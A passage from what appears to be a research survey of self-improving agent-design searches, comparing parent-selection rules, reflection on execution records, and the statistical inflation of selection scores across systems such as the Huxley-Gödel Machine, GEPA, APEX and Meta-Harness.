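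The zeros for paper review exaggerate the difference in ability. The initial agent scored 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues describe as an interface failure. The question has only two possible answers, so even guesses in the right format would score well above zero. A median of 0.0 means at least three of the five runs ended with an agent that scored zero, almost certainly for the same reason. The paper-review column mostly shows which versions learned to format an answer. The formatting problem could also lower scores on the robot task, because an agent that failed the first small test in either domain received zero for all remaining tasks in both.

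In the robot task, standing as tall as possible is a local optimum. A slight change in posture lowers the torso, and jumping raises it further but requires quite different behaviour. Agents from the full system almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often wrote rewards that left it standing tall. The archive can't explain this difference, because the hand-adapted version also had one, and the two systems' scores did not differ significantly. The local optimum arose in the robot's training on the test task, not in the search for agent designs, which had used only walking.

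Both papers removed the archive in much the same way, by making the newest agent the next parent. Neither tested a version that always returns to the best agent found so far, so the ablations show that discarding good designs is harmful but not whether keeping weak ones helps.

### Judging a parent by its descendants

Parent-selection rules usually favour agents with high scores, on the assumption that a good agent produces good children. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that this assumption often fails. An agent can do well on the benchmark and still make poor modifications to itself, while one with a mediocre score may start a lineage that keeps improving. They call this the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch".

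Their system judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is the share of tests that the whole clade has passed:

estimate = tests passed by the clade / all tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks, and its two children solve 3 of 10 each. Agent B solves only 4 of 10, but its two children solve 6 and 7. A's clade (A and its children) has solved 12 of 30 and B's has solved 17 of 30, so their estimates are 0.40 and 0.57. B is the more attractive parent, although A's own score is higher.

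The program uses Thompson sampling to choose which agent to edit. For each agent, it draws a random number from a distribution that is centred near the agent's estimate and is wider when there are few test results. It then edits the agent with the highest draw, so an agent with an uncertain estimate is occasionally chosen over one with a higher estimate. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out, so the search explores more at the start and concentrates on strong lineages towards the end.

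The Darwin Gödel Machine tests every new agent on a batch of tasks, so an agent that fails nine times in a row can still use up more tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides separately when to edit and when to test. It runs one agent on one task at a time and creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to a power between 0 and 1, is at least the number of agents. With a power of 0.5, for example, 400 tests allow about 20 agents.

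Wang, Piękos and colleagues measured how well each method's guidance predicted long-term improvement. The correlation was 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot for the clade estimate, but only 0.27 to 0.44 for the score-based guidance of the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA. This supports the claim that an agent's own score is a poor predictor of long-term improvement. But an agent without children can be judged only by its own score, so the clade estimate can't identify a promising new agent until the search has already produced and tested some of its children.

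The effect on the final agents was smaller. On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 56.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two other systems, and the search took less than half the processor time. SICA always edits its best agent, so its result could have provided the comparison missing from the ablations, but it ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

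Fu and colleagues object that the Huxley-Gödel Machine draws its test tasks at random, so an agent that happens to get easy tasks looks strong. SIFT uses the same 50 tasks for every agent. It also has a language model compare the code of two agents at a time, which takes much less computation than running them. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on its rank in these comparisons, its rank by accuracy, and how often it has already been a parent. With Qwen3-Coder-30B doing the tasks, SIFT's best agent solved 31.1% of Polyglot, against 30.5% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The difference is one or two tasks out of 225, well within the spread between SIFT's repeated runs with another model. SIFT had a clearer advantage in computing time, using 224 processor hours against 347.

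Systems also differ in which designs can become parents. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) searches over files of written instructions for an agent. It scores each potential parent by its accuracy, the average gain of its children so far, and how rarely the search has selected it. But a child can become a parent only if it scored higher than its own parent, a rule that would have excluded the designs at the Darwin Gödel Machine's two dips. Children that don't qualify stay on record as inspiration for later proposals.

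| System | Designs it can edit next | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| SICA | only the best agent | high score, low cost and short running time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents | every working agent | high score, few children |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | every agent in the archive | high pass rate across the clade |
| SIFT | every agent in the archive | high rank by judge and accuracy, few earlier selections |
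| MetaSkill-Evolve | designs that beat their parent | high score, past gains of children, few earlier selections |

### Search rules at a fixed budget

Telling such rules apart takes far more runs than are practical in most agent searches. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, managed enough runs by using tasks that need fewer resources. ("Harness" here means the search procedure, not the agent design.) Four language models wrote programs for three mathematical problems, such as packing circles into a square. Gupta and colleagues compared 30 search procedures on all 12 combinations of model and problem, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Within each combination, every procedure had the same number of attempts.

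Their baseline always edits the best program found so far, a rule the ablations did not include. They ran it 100 times for each problem with the two smaller models and 30 times with the two larger ones, which showed how much its results vary by chance. They ran each competing procedure five times and compared its best result with the best of five baseline runs.

One simple archive keeps the highest-scoring programs and picks a parent from among them at random. This gave no significant gain on any of the 12 combinations, regardless of how many programs it kept. Another variant usually edits the best program but occasionally picks any earlier program, including low-scoring ones. This helped on some combinations, including both larger models on a geometry problem about triangles, but lowered scores on others.

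The best procedure overall picked from the full history 20% of the time. In resampled comparisons, it beat the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations 91% of the time. The p-value was 0.023, which would be significant if this were the only procedure tested. But the best of 30 procedures will often look good by chance, and the p-value corrected for this was 0.68. OpenEvolve, a popular open-source system, divides its programs into several populations and deliberately keeps different types. Its full version came last, beating the baseline in only 3% of the comparisons.

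Archives may still be useful for agent design despite these results. With only five runs per procedure, the comparison could detect only large effects. The programs solved mathematical problems and did not modify themselves, so a bad edit could not damage the editor. The baseline also had five fresh starts, so if one run got trapped, another could still succeed. A two-week search leaves little room for restarts, so it may need an archive more. Still, this is the most careful comparison of search rules so far, and it does not support using one archive rule for every problem.

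Gupta and colleagues therefore tried choosing the procedure during the search. They started 12 runs with different procedures and kept the best five after a quarter of the run, the best two after half, and the best one after three-quarters. Together, this was equivalent to five complete runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five runs of the baseline and 82.49% for five runs of one procedure picked at random. The gain over the baseline is modest and depends on the timing of the cuts. For most combinations, the ranking of the runs was already close to the final one after half a run, but after a tenth it predicted the final ranking weakly at best. Early cuts can therefore remove runs that would have finished well.

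### When to leave the leader

Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *Organon*, an agent that can rewrite its search procedure during a run, including the rule for choosing parents. They gave it 21 tasks in programming, mathematics and systems design, with up to 100 attempts at each. The candidates were again programs, not agent designs. The logs record why Organon changed a rule and what happened afterwards.

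In a task about planning a cleaning route, the selection rule favoured high-ranking programs, so six of eight attempts modified a leading program that had stopped improving, and all six made it worse. Organon then cut a program's selection weight by 70% for each of the last four selections that had picked it. Later, an attempt that borrowed from another program ended a plateau of 20 attempts.

On LayerNorm, a GPU kernel task, spreading the search wasted attempts. Organon had added a bonus for programs that differed from the leading one, which directed attempts to other families of programs while only the leader's lineage was still improving. Organon then replaced the bonus with extra weight on the leader.

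Preserving compact programs for redesign could work on one task and fail on another. In a box-stacking task, redesigns produced large gains only when the parent program was smaller than about 27 kilobytes. Organon found that its rule of keeping the highest scorers had removed such programs, so it began to preserve the best compact one. On VGG16, a kernel task, it also reserved some attempts for redesigning compact ancestors, but dropped the policy after thirteen redesigns failed to match the best programs in their batches.

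Crediting programs for their descendants' success, the idea behind the Huxley-Gödel Machine, hurt results on a third kernel task, ConvDiv. Organon rated each program by its own result or its best child's, whichever was higher. This kept a parent that ran 1.13 times as fast as the reference code ranked above a program that ran 2.85 times as fast, and led to the two worst results of the batch. Organon then cut the weight given to descendants to 5%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine averages over all descendants, so one good child has less influence, but a weak parent can still benefit from its children's success.

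Two other runs show why old designs are worth storing even if the search seldom returns to them. In a task about balancing weights, a faulty rule had kept the five weakest programs and discarded better ones. After Organon corrected the rule, one of the discarded programs returned and became an ancestor of the final winner. In a task about reordering database columns, a program that had been the best on one dataset dropped out of the active population early. It had produced only one child, but all the leading programs descended from that child.

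On ConvDiv, Organon eventually adopted a rule that concentrated selection on the strongest lineages and reopened the whole population only after ten selections without a new best score. Ahmed and colleagues analysed one run per task, and several parts of the procedure changed during each run, so they don't claim that any particular change caused the later gains. A rule like this would also be harder to use in agent design, where noisy scores can make progress appear to have stalled when it hasn't.

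## Does reflecting on earlier candidates help the search escape a local optimum?

An archive gives the meta agent designs to edit and material to read, such as earlier designs, their scores and the records of their runs. To reflect, the meta agent reads some of this material and writes a diagnosis that shapes its next proposal.

Whether reflecting on earlier candidates helps depends on what the model reads. Controlled experiments give the strongest support for full execution records, followed by comparisons between runs of different agents. There is little support for showing only past designs and scores, and in the most direct test, the meta agent produced worse agents when it saw everything it had tried than when that history was hidden. Most of these experiments compare final scores, often on the selection set, so they give only indirect evidence of whether reflection helped a stuck search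 escape a local optimum.

### Four practices called reflection

| Practice | How it could widen the search | How it could narrow the search |
|---|---|---|
| Criticising a draft before it is scored | the model rejects near-copies of earlier designs | the model also rejects unfamiliar designs that would have worked |
| Reading past designs with their scores | the model sees which ideas it has already used | the model imitates whatever scored best |
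| Diagnosing execution records | a record can show that a good idea failed because of a bug | each repair patches the current design |
| Comparing candidates on the same task | a design can pick up a skill from an unrelated one | designs become more alike as they borrow |

Execution records could help with a problem Ran and colleagues found in their kernel runs: searches dropped new ideas after one weak attempt. A score of 25% doesn't show why an idea failed, but an execution record might show that a new tool crashed on half the tasks, which is a reason to repair the tool and keep the idea.

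Criticism of drafts has the least evidence supporting it. In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4o criticises each draft twice, but El and colleagues kept a revision step in every version of the method they compared, so they did not test whether that step helps.

### Showing the meta agent what it has tried

El and colleagues varied which designs from the archive the meta agent received. Each search began with seven hand-made designs and ran for 30 iterations, with GPT-4o as the meta agent and GPT-3.5 answering the questions. One version gave GPT-4o every earlier design with its scores, as in Meta Agent Search. Another gave it only the seven hand-made designs each time, so it had no record of the designs it had already produced. The third gave it the seven designs with the best scores so far.

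Each version ran three times on four benchmarks. On three of them, the selection set had 128 questions and the test set had 200. On the fourth, GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the selection set had 32 questions, each asked five times, and the test set had 160. Test scores are for the design with the best selection score. Figures in brackets are the spreads over the three runs.

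| Benchmark and question set | All earlier designs | Seven seeds | Seven best | Best seed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, selection | 71.4 (2.0) | 72.5 (4.2) | 74.4 (3.2) | |
| Reading comprehension, test | 71.9 (3.2) | 72.6 (7.8) | 73.2 (5.1) | 64.8 (1.3) |
| Mathematics, selection | 41.4 (6.2) | 56.2 (10.5) | 56.5 (4.7) | |
| Mathematics, test | 41.2 (4.8) | 51.8 (7.6) | 53.5 (2.0) | 38.4 (2.8) |
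| General knowledge, selection | 74.7 (2.0) | 76.3 (1.6) | 76.6 (2.7) | |
| General knowledge, test | 66.2 (4.2) | 67.8 (0.8) | 65.8 (3.3) | 62.8 (2.3) |
| GPQA, selection | 32.3 (2.6) | 35.2 (2.8) | 33.8 (2.2) | |
| GPQA, test | 29.7 (2.7) | 31.3 (0.0) | 28.5 (3.1) | 30.0 (2.4) |
| Average, selection | 55.0 | 60.0 | 60.3 | |
| Average, test | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 49.0 |

Showing the designer all earlier designs gave the lowest average on both the validation and test sets. Most of the gap comes from mathematics, where the version that saw only the seeds led by 10.6 points on test. On the other three benchmarks, the seeds-only version led by 0.7 to 1.6 points, well within the spreads. The full history does not appear to have helped, and it probably hurt in mathematics.

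El and colleagues conclude that showing GPT-4o only the best earlier designs works better than showing it all designs or only the seeds. The seven-best version leads the seeds-only version by 0.3 points on the selection set but trails it by 0.7 on the test set. On GPQA, the design chosen by the seven-best version scored 28.5, below the best seed design's 30.0, so 30 iterations of search brought no improvement there. The average drop from selection to test was 2.8 points when GPT-4o saw all designs, 4.1 when it saw only the seeds, and 5.1 when it saw the seven best. With three runs per version, these differences are only suggestive, but they give no reason to prefer the seven best to the seeds.

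The experiment also does not show why the full history did badly. By the last iteration, its prompt contained about 36 designs, many of them poor, while the other two versions always showed seven, so the effect of a longer prompt cannot be separated from the effect of showing worse designs. The full history lowered the quality of the designs overall. The 15 best designs in each run had an average selection score of 44.0, compared with 51.2 when the prompt showed the seeds and 53.1 when it showed the seven best.

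Agents from the full-history version varied most in which questions they answered correctly, and those from the seven-best version generally varied least. However, high-scoring agents look alike under this measure, so weak designs can seem more varied than they are. A second measure, which counts matching successes and failures equally, showed similar trends.

Coverage is the share of questions that at least one of a version's 90 agents solved. It was highest for the seeds-only version, at 95.9%, compared with 94.4% for the seven-best version and 94.2% for the full-history version. The differences are small partly because two of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, where 90 agents will between them get almost every answer by luck. Still, the seeds-only version, which was given nothing about its own earlier designs, explored at least as widely as the others, and its designs were the cheapest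 to run.

*LEMCA* (2026) reports a related result from control engineering, where a language model designs software to control a machine. Its search keeps a population of designs and a written log summarising past evaluations. Removing the log did no harm, and the search often reached good designs at least as fast without it. In simpler versions that always refined the best or the latest design, the log led to steady progress but could also keep the search close to poor early choices.

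### A better average and a lower maximum

Reflecting on earlier attempts can leave an agent stuck at a local optimum. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *APEX* with Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent writes a short critique after each attempt and reads it before the next. The agent had 20 attempts of ten steps each in a five-by-five maze of rooms, and could see only its current room and the exits. Reflexion found a route to a reward of 40 points and kept repeating it, so it never found the room worth 80. An agent with no memory of earlier attempts sometimes found that room.

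The same two agents then played three text adventure games, 50 times each. In most cases Reflexion had the higher average score and the memoryless agent had the higher maximum. Li and colleagues call this exploration collapse, in which the agent settles into a narrow routine and stops looking for alternatives, while its average stays high enough that the problem is easy to miss.

These agents were learning to play, not writing agent designs, so the result applies to design search only by analogy. If it does apply, it matters more for a designer than for a player, because a player benefits from a good average while a design search keeps only its best candidate. Reflection that raises the average but lowers the maximum therefore makes the search worse.

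Li and colleagues' remedy, APEX, keeps an explicit map of what the agent has done and what it could still try. Each point on the map is a milestone, such as "collect the brass lantern", and an arrow from one milestone to another means the first must come before the second. The map also records how often the agent has attempted each milestone and how much reward followed.

During an attempt, a program picks the next milestone from those whose prerequisites the agent has met. Untried milestones come first. Among the rest, it uses Thompson sampling, the same kind of random draw that the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses to choose parents, so a milestone with uncertain rewards still gets chances. After every five attempts, a language model corrects the map and updates the rewards, passing some credit back to prerequisites:

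credit(v) = reward(v) + 0.6 × the sum of the credits of the attempted milestones that v directly enables

Suppose a key earns nothing by itself but opens a room worth 10 points. The key then gets a credit of 6, so the agent has a reason to fetch it again.

Fork Discovery is the step that widens the search. A language model reads summaries of the recent attempts, looks for available actions that the agent never took, and adds up to six of them to the map as new milestones. The hints that restarted some of Ran and colleagues' molecule searches came from people who already knew a better solution, whereas Fork Discovery needs only the agent's own records. However, it can't propose anything that those records don't suggest.

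Over the last five of 50 attempts, APEX had the highest average on all nine games tested. Its lead over the next-best method was small on some games (322 against 314 on Detective) and large on others (103.4 against 56.8 on Deephome). Li and colleagues also tested versions of APEX with one part removed or replaced on three of the games.

| Version | Zork1 | Pentari | Ztuu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 59.8 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
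| APEX without Fork Discovery | 65.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 |
| APEX with a plain list instead of a map | 52.1 | 27.0 | 12.0 |
| APEX with the best-known milestone chosen 90% of the time | 48.0 | 35.0 | 1.0 |
| Full APEX | 73.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 |

On Ztuu, APEX without Fork Discovery did no better than Reflexion. The logs also contain two searches that left a plateau. In Pentari, the agent had often passed a chest without deliberately trying to open it. After Fork Discovery added "Open Chest" to the map, the average score rose from 28 to 43. In another game, the score rose from 33 to 71 after a new milestone was added for restoring a city's power, while Reflexion stayed between 30 and 40.

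The spreads Li and colleagues report appear to describe the last five attempts of one run, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between runs. When APEX reflected more often, updating its map after every attempt instead of every five, its Zork1 score fell to 34.6, below the memoryless agent's 39.8.

APEX also did best on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on realistic websites, scoring 55.9% over the last three of five attempts at each task. An agent that only reread transcripts of its past attempts scored 50.5%, Reflexion 44.3% and the memoryless agent 42.3%. On the games, however, Reflexion's critiques had worked better than raw transcripts.

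### Reading the records of failed runs

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of execution records in agent design. Its meta agent is the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. It can read a folder containing the code, scores and full execution records of every earlier candidate. The folder is far too large for a prompt, so the meta agent searches it with ordinary file commands and chooses which files to open. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files before each round of proposals.

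On a text classification task, Lee and colleagues limited what the meta agent could read and kept the rest of the search the same. They also ran a baseline that generated each design from the starting point, without using earlier ones. All scores are accuracies on the selection set.

| What the meta agent could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier candidates | 34.0 | 44.2 |
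| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full execution records | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Showing the designer the code and scores of earlier candidates gave no advantage over drawing candidates independently, which agrees with El and colleagues' result for a much older model. Summaries didn't help either. With full records, the median candidate was better than the best candidate from any other version.

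Selection scores tend to be higher than test scores, and Lee and colleagues give no test scores for the restricted versions. But the design they chose from the full version scored 48.6% on test questions, which is above the other versions' best selection scores, so the gap is probably real. However, the comparison covers only one task and doesn't show how much results vary across repeated searches. The versions also had the same number of evaluations but differed in how much text was read, and one evaluation can produce up to ten million tokens (word fragments) of records.

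In a search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the meta agent used records of earlier candidates to find a likely cause of two failures. The first two candidates each combined a structural repair with rewritten prompts, and both scored worse than their predecessors. The meta agent noticed that they shared the prompt changes, suspected those were the cause, and tested the structural repairs separately. With only the two low scores, it could easily have dropped the repairs along with the prompts. It later moved to a safer change that only added to the existing design, and this became the best candidate of the run.

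*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a more widely used system, applies the same idea to prompts alone. It keeps an agent's workflow fixed and rewrites the instructions for its steps. In each iteration, it picks a parent from a pool of candidates and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the current instruction, the run records, the scores and any written feedback, such as compiler errors. The model identifies which parts of the instruction caused the failures and rewrites the instruction. If the new version does better than its parent on the same tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger selection set and adds it to the pool.

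The resulting instructions can be very specific. One step in a question-answering agent writes a second search query after reading the first results. Its original instruction was a single line listing the inputs and the output. GEPA replaced this with an instruction to search for what the first query missed. For example, if the first result gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the second query should name the region.

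GEPA chooses parents by their results on individual tasks. It finds the best score on each task, keeps every candidate that achieves at least one of them, and drops any candidate that another one matches or beats throughout. It then picks at random, in proportion to the number of tasks on which a candidate has the best score. Suppose three prompts have these results on four tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
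|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

C drops out because A scores at least as well on every task. A has the best score on three tasks and B on two, so A becomes the parent 60% of the time and B 40%. A search that always edited the best prompt would never return to B, the only prompt that solves task 4.

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's rule with two others and kept reflection the same in all three. With the small model Qwen3 8B, the average test score on four benchmarks rose by 12.4 points under GEPA's rule, by 6.1 when the search always edited the best prompt, and by 5.1 when it kept a pool of the four best. On an instruction-following benchmark, always editing the best prompt led to a final score of 30.4%, below the original prompt's 36.9%. In the example they show of a search using that rule, the search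 found one improvement, then used up its budget on repeated attempts to refine it without finding another.

The archive experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents lacked this comparison with a rule that always edits the best candidate. The comparison also uses test scores, which matters because GEPA's validation scores tend to overstate performance. It supports keeping specialists as parents, but it does not isolate the effect of reflection, since all three versions reflected. It does show that reflecting on failures was not enough to prevent stalling, because the same model, given the same kind of feedback, got stuck when the parent rule was greedy. Lee and colleagues also ran GEPA on their classification task, where its best prompt scored 40.2% on the selection set, compared with 44.2% from independent draws. However, GEPA was a rival to their own system, and the task may suit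 changes to code better than changes to prompts.

Records of earlier attempts may help even when they contain no benchmark tasks. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent edits its own code after reading records of its earlier edits. It receives no task scores during the search, so every benchmark task is held out. The researchers ran two parallel lines of agents for ten generations and averaged their results on 120 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

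| Version | GPT-5.6 models | DeepSeek V4 models |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 75.0 | 81.7 |
| No access to earlier records | 74.2 | 83.8 |
| Initial agent makes every edit | 74.6 | 83.8 |
| Full system | 76.2 | 86.7 |

Scores were two to three points higher with access to records, a difference of about three tasks in 120. A difference that small could be due to chance, though it favored access in both model families.

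### Comparing runs across tasks and lineages

The record of a single failed run often doesn't show whether the agent failed because of a general weakness or because of something peculiar to the task. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues built on the search rules of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, therefore gives the editing agent two records at a time when possible.

The system compares runs in two ways. In a "reaction-norm mutation", the agent reads records of its own runs on two tasks, at least one of which failed, and looks for a pattern they share. In a "cross-lineage hybridization", it reads its own run and the run of an agent from another branch of the archive on the same task. If the other agent succeeded, the difference between the runs suggests what to change. The agent has to work out what the other one did better and build that into its own program without copying code.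 When neither comparison is available, the system uses a single failed run.

To make such pairs more common, the program tests agents more often on tasks that some earlier agent failed. The comparisons need no extra test runs because the records are already in the archive.

Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. An agent consists of many parts, some of them faulty, and a task succeeds only if all the parts it needs are sound. The chance that an edit removes a fault is then:

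chance of a fix = s × the share of suspected parts that are actually faulty

Here s is the chance that the editor repairs a faulty part after picking it. Suppose s is 0.8 and a failed task used five parts, one of them faulty. The editor has a 16% chance of fixing the fault. If a second task failed because of the same fault and used only two of those five parts, the fault must be in one of those two, and the chance rises to 40%. But if different faults caused the failures, the shared parts may all be working, and the comparison would then point the editor to the wrong parts. Liu and colleagues prove that comparisons help if the evidence is sound. Their simulations assume this advantage, so they show how better diagnosis would speed up a search, but not that language models diagnose faults better by making comparisons.

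The evidence for that comes from searches on 60 Polyglot tasks, each with 200 test runs and the same starting agent, which solved 50.8%.

| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of comparison | 93.2% |
| Without comparisons across tasks | 79.7% |
| Without comparisons across lineages | 74.6% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, single failures only | 77.9% |

The full system leads every other version by at least eight tasks. The other three are within about three tasks of each other, so their order means little. At face value, either comparison alone added almost nothing, while the two together added 15 points. The two may complement each other, but one lucky search could also produce this result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of these searches limited the number of independent runs.

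The Polyglot scores also come from the tasks that guided the search. On two software-repair benchmarks that the search didn't use, the full system's agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points over the initial agent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent lost 3.4 points on the first and gained 1.6 on the second. The lead on Polyglot is therefore unlikely to come only from overfitting to the selection tasks. A lucky search could still explain it, because all these scores come from the same two evolved agents.

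### Can models find the cause of a failure?

All of these methods assume that a language model can read a record and work out what went wrong. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with 1,821 recorded runs from six kinds of task, including text games, household chores and travel planning. Two language models annotated the failures in each run, and a human expert settled disagreements about the important ones. The models under test had to detect whether a run contained a failure worth fixing, locate the steps where it occurred, and diagnose the cause.

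GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B each passed all three stages on fewer than 30% of the runs. Detection was about 94% correct, partly because nearly all the runs contained failures. On travel planning, where mistakes were subtler, GPT-4.1's detection was only 66% correct. More runs failed at diagnosis than at any other stage. Both models are now old, and the stronger models in recent agent designers may do considerably better.

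Huang and colleagues also checked whether a correct diagnosis helped an agent avoid a similar mistake later. For errors in single actions, agents avoided the mistake in 48.5% of cases when the model had got all three stages right, and in 37.3% of the other cases. Judging from the group sizes, agents avoided the repeat only about 21% of the time when the model located the failure but misdiagnosed it. A confident wrong explanation may be worse than a vague one. But these are correlations, and mistakes that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid.

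On the text games, agents were also much less likely to avoid a known mistake when nine unrelated runs came between the lesson and the test. When the lesson came from a different game, every learning method scored below an agent that had learned nothing, because agents applied old lessons too rigidly. A meta agent could have the same problem when it applies a diagnosis of one design to a quite different one.

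Even a good lesson has no effect if the model ignores it. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested whether four existing agent systems behaved differently when their stored experience was altered. Some of this experience was raw, meaning full records of successful runs, and the rest was condensed into short lessons. The researchers shuffled the steps of raw records, replaced records and lessons with ones from unrelated tasks, and filled some lessons with meaningless symbols.

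Damaging the raw records usually lowered performance sharply, while damaging the condensed lessons usually made little difference. The ReasoningBank system stores only condensed lessons. Removing them lowered its scores on web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant text or symbols hardly did. The agents seem to have benefited from having a block of advice in the prompt without using its content. Larger models solved more tasks but showed the same pattern.

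This is partly because many lessons were vague or did not fit the current task. Zhao and colleagues looked at web tasks that an agent solved without lessons but failed with them. For Qwen3-32B, between 62% and 79% of these failures, depending on the website, happened because a lesson distracted the agent from its goal. On question-answering tasks, even raw records often made little difference, because the model's own knowledge was enough.

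Although these agents were solving tasks rather than designing other agents, the pattern fits Lee and colleagues' ablation, in which full records helped a meta agent and summaries did not. But the pattern is not universal, since Ran and colleagues found rules in ExLLM's written summary that limited the search to a few network nodes, and Reflexion's critiques were enough to keep an agent on one route through a maze. Agents may be more likely to follow a short, concrete instruction, whether or not it is right, than a general lesson.

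A designer could also keep notes on which kinds of its own changes have helped and which have not. In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, Yusen Hu (2026) tested this with ACE, a method that maintains a growing "playbook" of advice for an agent. Each task came up only once. Hu gave the model that writes the playbook a memory of its own, and in one version prepared that memory through practice runs. Neither version reliably beat ordinary ACE. With a smaller model, the version with memory wrote a much longer playbook and performed worse.

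On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark of tool use, even ordinary ACE had no consistent advantage over agents that did not adapt. Hu examined 74 tasks that agents often failed, using the benchmark's internal files and run records. The audit reports described problems with the benchmark for all 74 tasks, and a well-supported fault in the agent for only 35. Because Hu selected tasks with many failures, these figures do not give the benchmark's overall error rate. For the other 39 tasks, a meta agent asked to explain the low score would have been looking for a fault in the agent that the audit could not establish.

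## Why does the score used for selection overstate the improvement?

After a meta agent diagnoses a failure and rewrites a design, the loop scores the new design on a limited set of tasks to decide whether the change helped. For one design fixed in advance, chance raises its score about as often as it lowers it. But a search scores many designs and keeps the one with the highest score, which favours lucky designs, so the winning score tends to be too high. This error can grow when the search reuses the same tasks for many rounds, and when designs come to depend on peculiarities of those tasks.

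A design's inflation is its score on the selection set minus its score on held-out tasks. A gain's overstatement is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out tasks. Suppose a search starts from a design that scores 50% on the selection set and 48% on held-out tasks, and ends with one that scores 70% and 58%. Inflation is 2 points for the starting design and 12 for the final one. The gain is 20 points on the selection set and 10 on held-out tasks, so the overstatement is 10 points, which equals the final design's inflation minus the starting design's.

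### How far off a score can be by chance

An agent that can solve half of all tasks of some kind will rarely solve exactly 10 out of 20. The standard error of its score is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.11, or about 11 points

A score of 40% or 60% would therefore be unremarkable.

Running the agent several times on the same tasks removes only part of this error. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates the randomness in which tasks a benchmark contains from the randomness in an agent's attempts at a given task. Repeated runs average out only the randomness in attempts. Suppose an agent solves half of all puzzles 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. With one run on 20 puzzles, the standard error is 11 points. Five runs, the number Hu and colleagues used on their 20 ARC puzzles, reduce it to about 8. Even unlimited runs leave almost 7, because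 the 20 puzzles may include too many easy ones. If the agent always solves or always fails each puzzle, repeated runs don't reduce the error.

Comparing two designs on the same tasks removes another part of the error, because it cancels the effect of some tasks being easier than others (ZayxShawn, 2026, *PACE*). The difference in scores then depends only on the tasks that exactly one design solves. If two equally good designs disagree on 12% of tasks, the standard error of their difference on 20 shared tasks is about 8 points, compared with 16 if each design had its own 20 tasks. Even 8 points is larger than many of the improvements an agent designer is looking for.

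### The winner's curse

A measured score combines a design's quality with its luck. The best score in a group usually belongs to a design that was both good and lucky, and the luck won't carry over to new tasks. This effect, called the winner's curse, arises even if every individual score is unbiased, because the bias comes from picking the highest.

In decision analysis, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that decision makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. With three equally valuable options and independent estimates, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, because true value then has more influence on which one gets the highest estimate. A correction to the paper's simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007) put the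 average overestimate at 0.54 standard errors, rather than the 0.22 originally published, when neighbouring options are one standard error apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart.

An agent designer often compares several rewrites of the same design, which may differ little in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, model this case. In each round, a language model writes K candidates from the incumbent, and a program scores them and the incumbent on the same n tasks. For candidate k:

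measured gain = Δ_k + c + η_k

Δ_k is the candidate's true gain over the incumbent. The error c is the same for every candidate in the round, because they all face the same incumbent on the same tasks. η_k is the candidate's own luck. The model assumes that all three are independent and follow normal distributions. The shared error moves all candidates up or down together, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and on fresh tasks it averages zero. The expected overstatement depends on these quantities:

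- s is the standard deviation of the true gains, so it measures how much the candidates really differ.
- v is the noise variance per task, defined as half the variance across tasks of the difference between two candidates' results.
- e² = v / n is the variance of a candidate's own luck.
- σ² = s² + e² is the variance of the candidates' measured gains within a round.
- h² = s² / σ² is the share of that variance that comes from real differences.
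- κ is the average of the highest of K draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

On average, the winner's measured score is σκ above the average candidate's. Only the fraction h² of this lead is real, so for the best of K candidates on fresh tasks:

expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Animal breeders use the same relation to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring.

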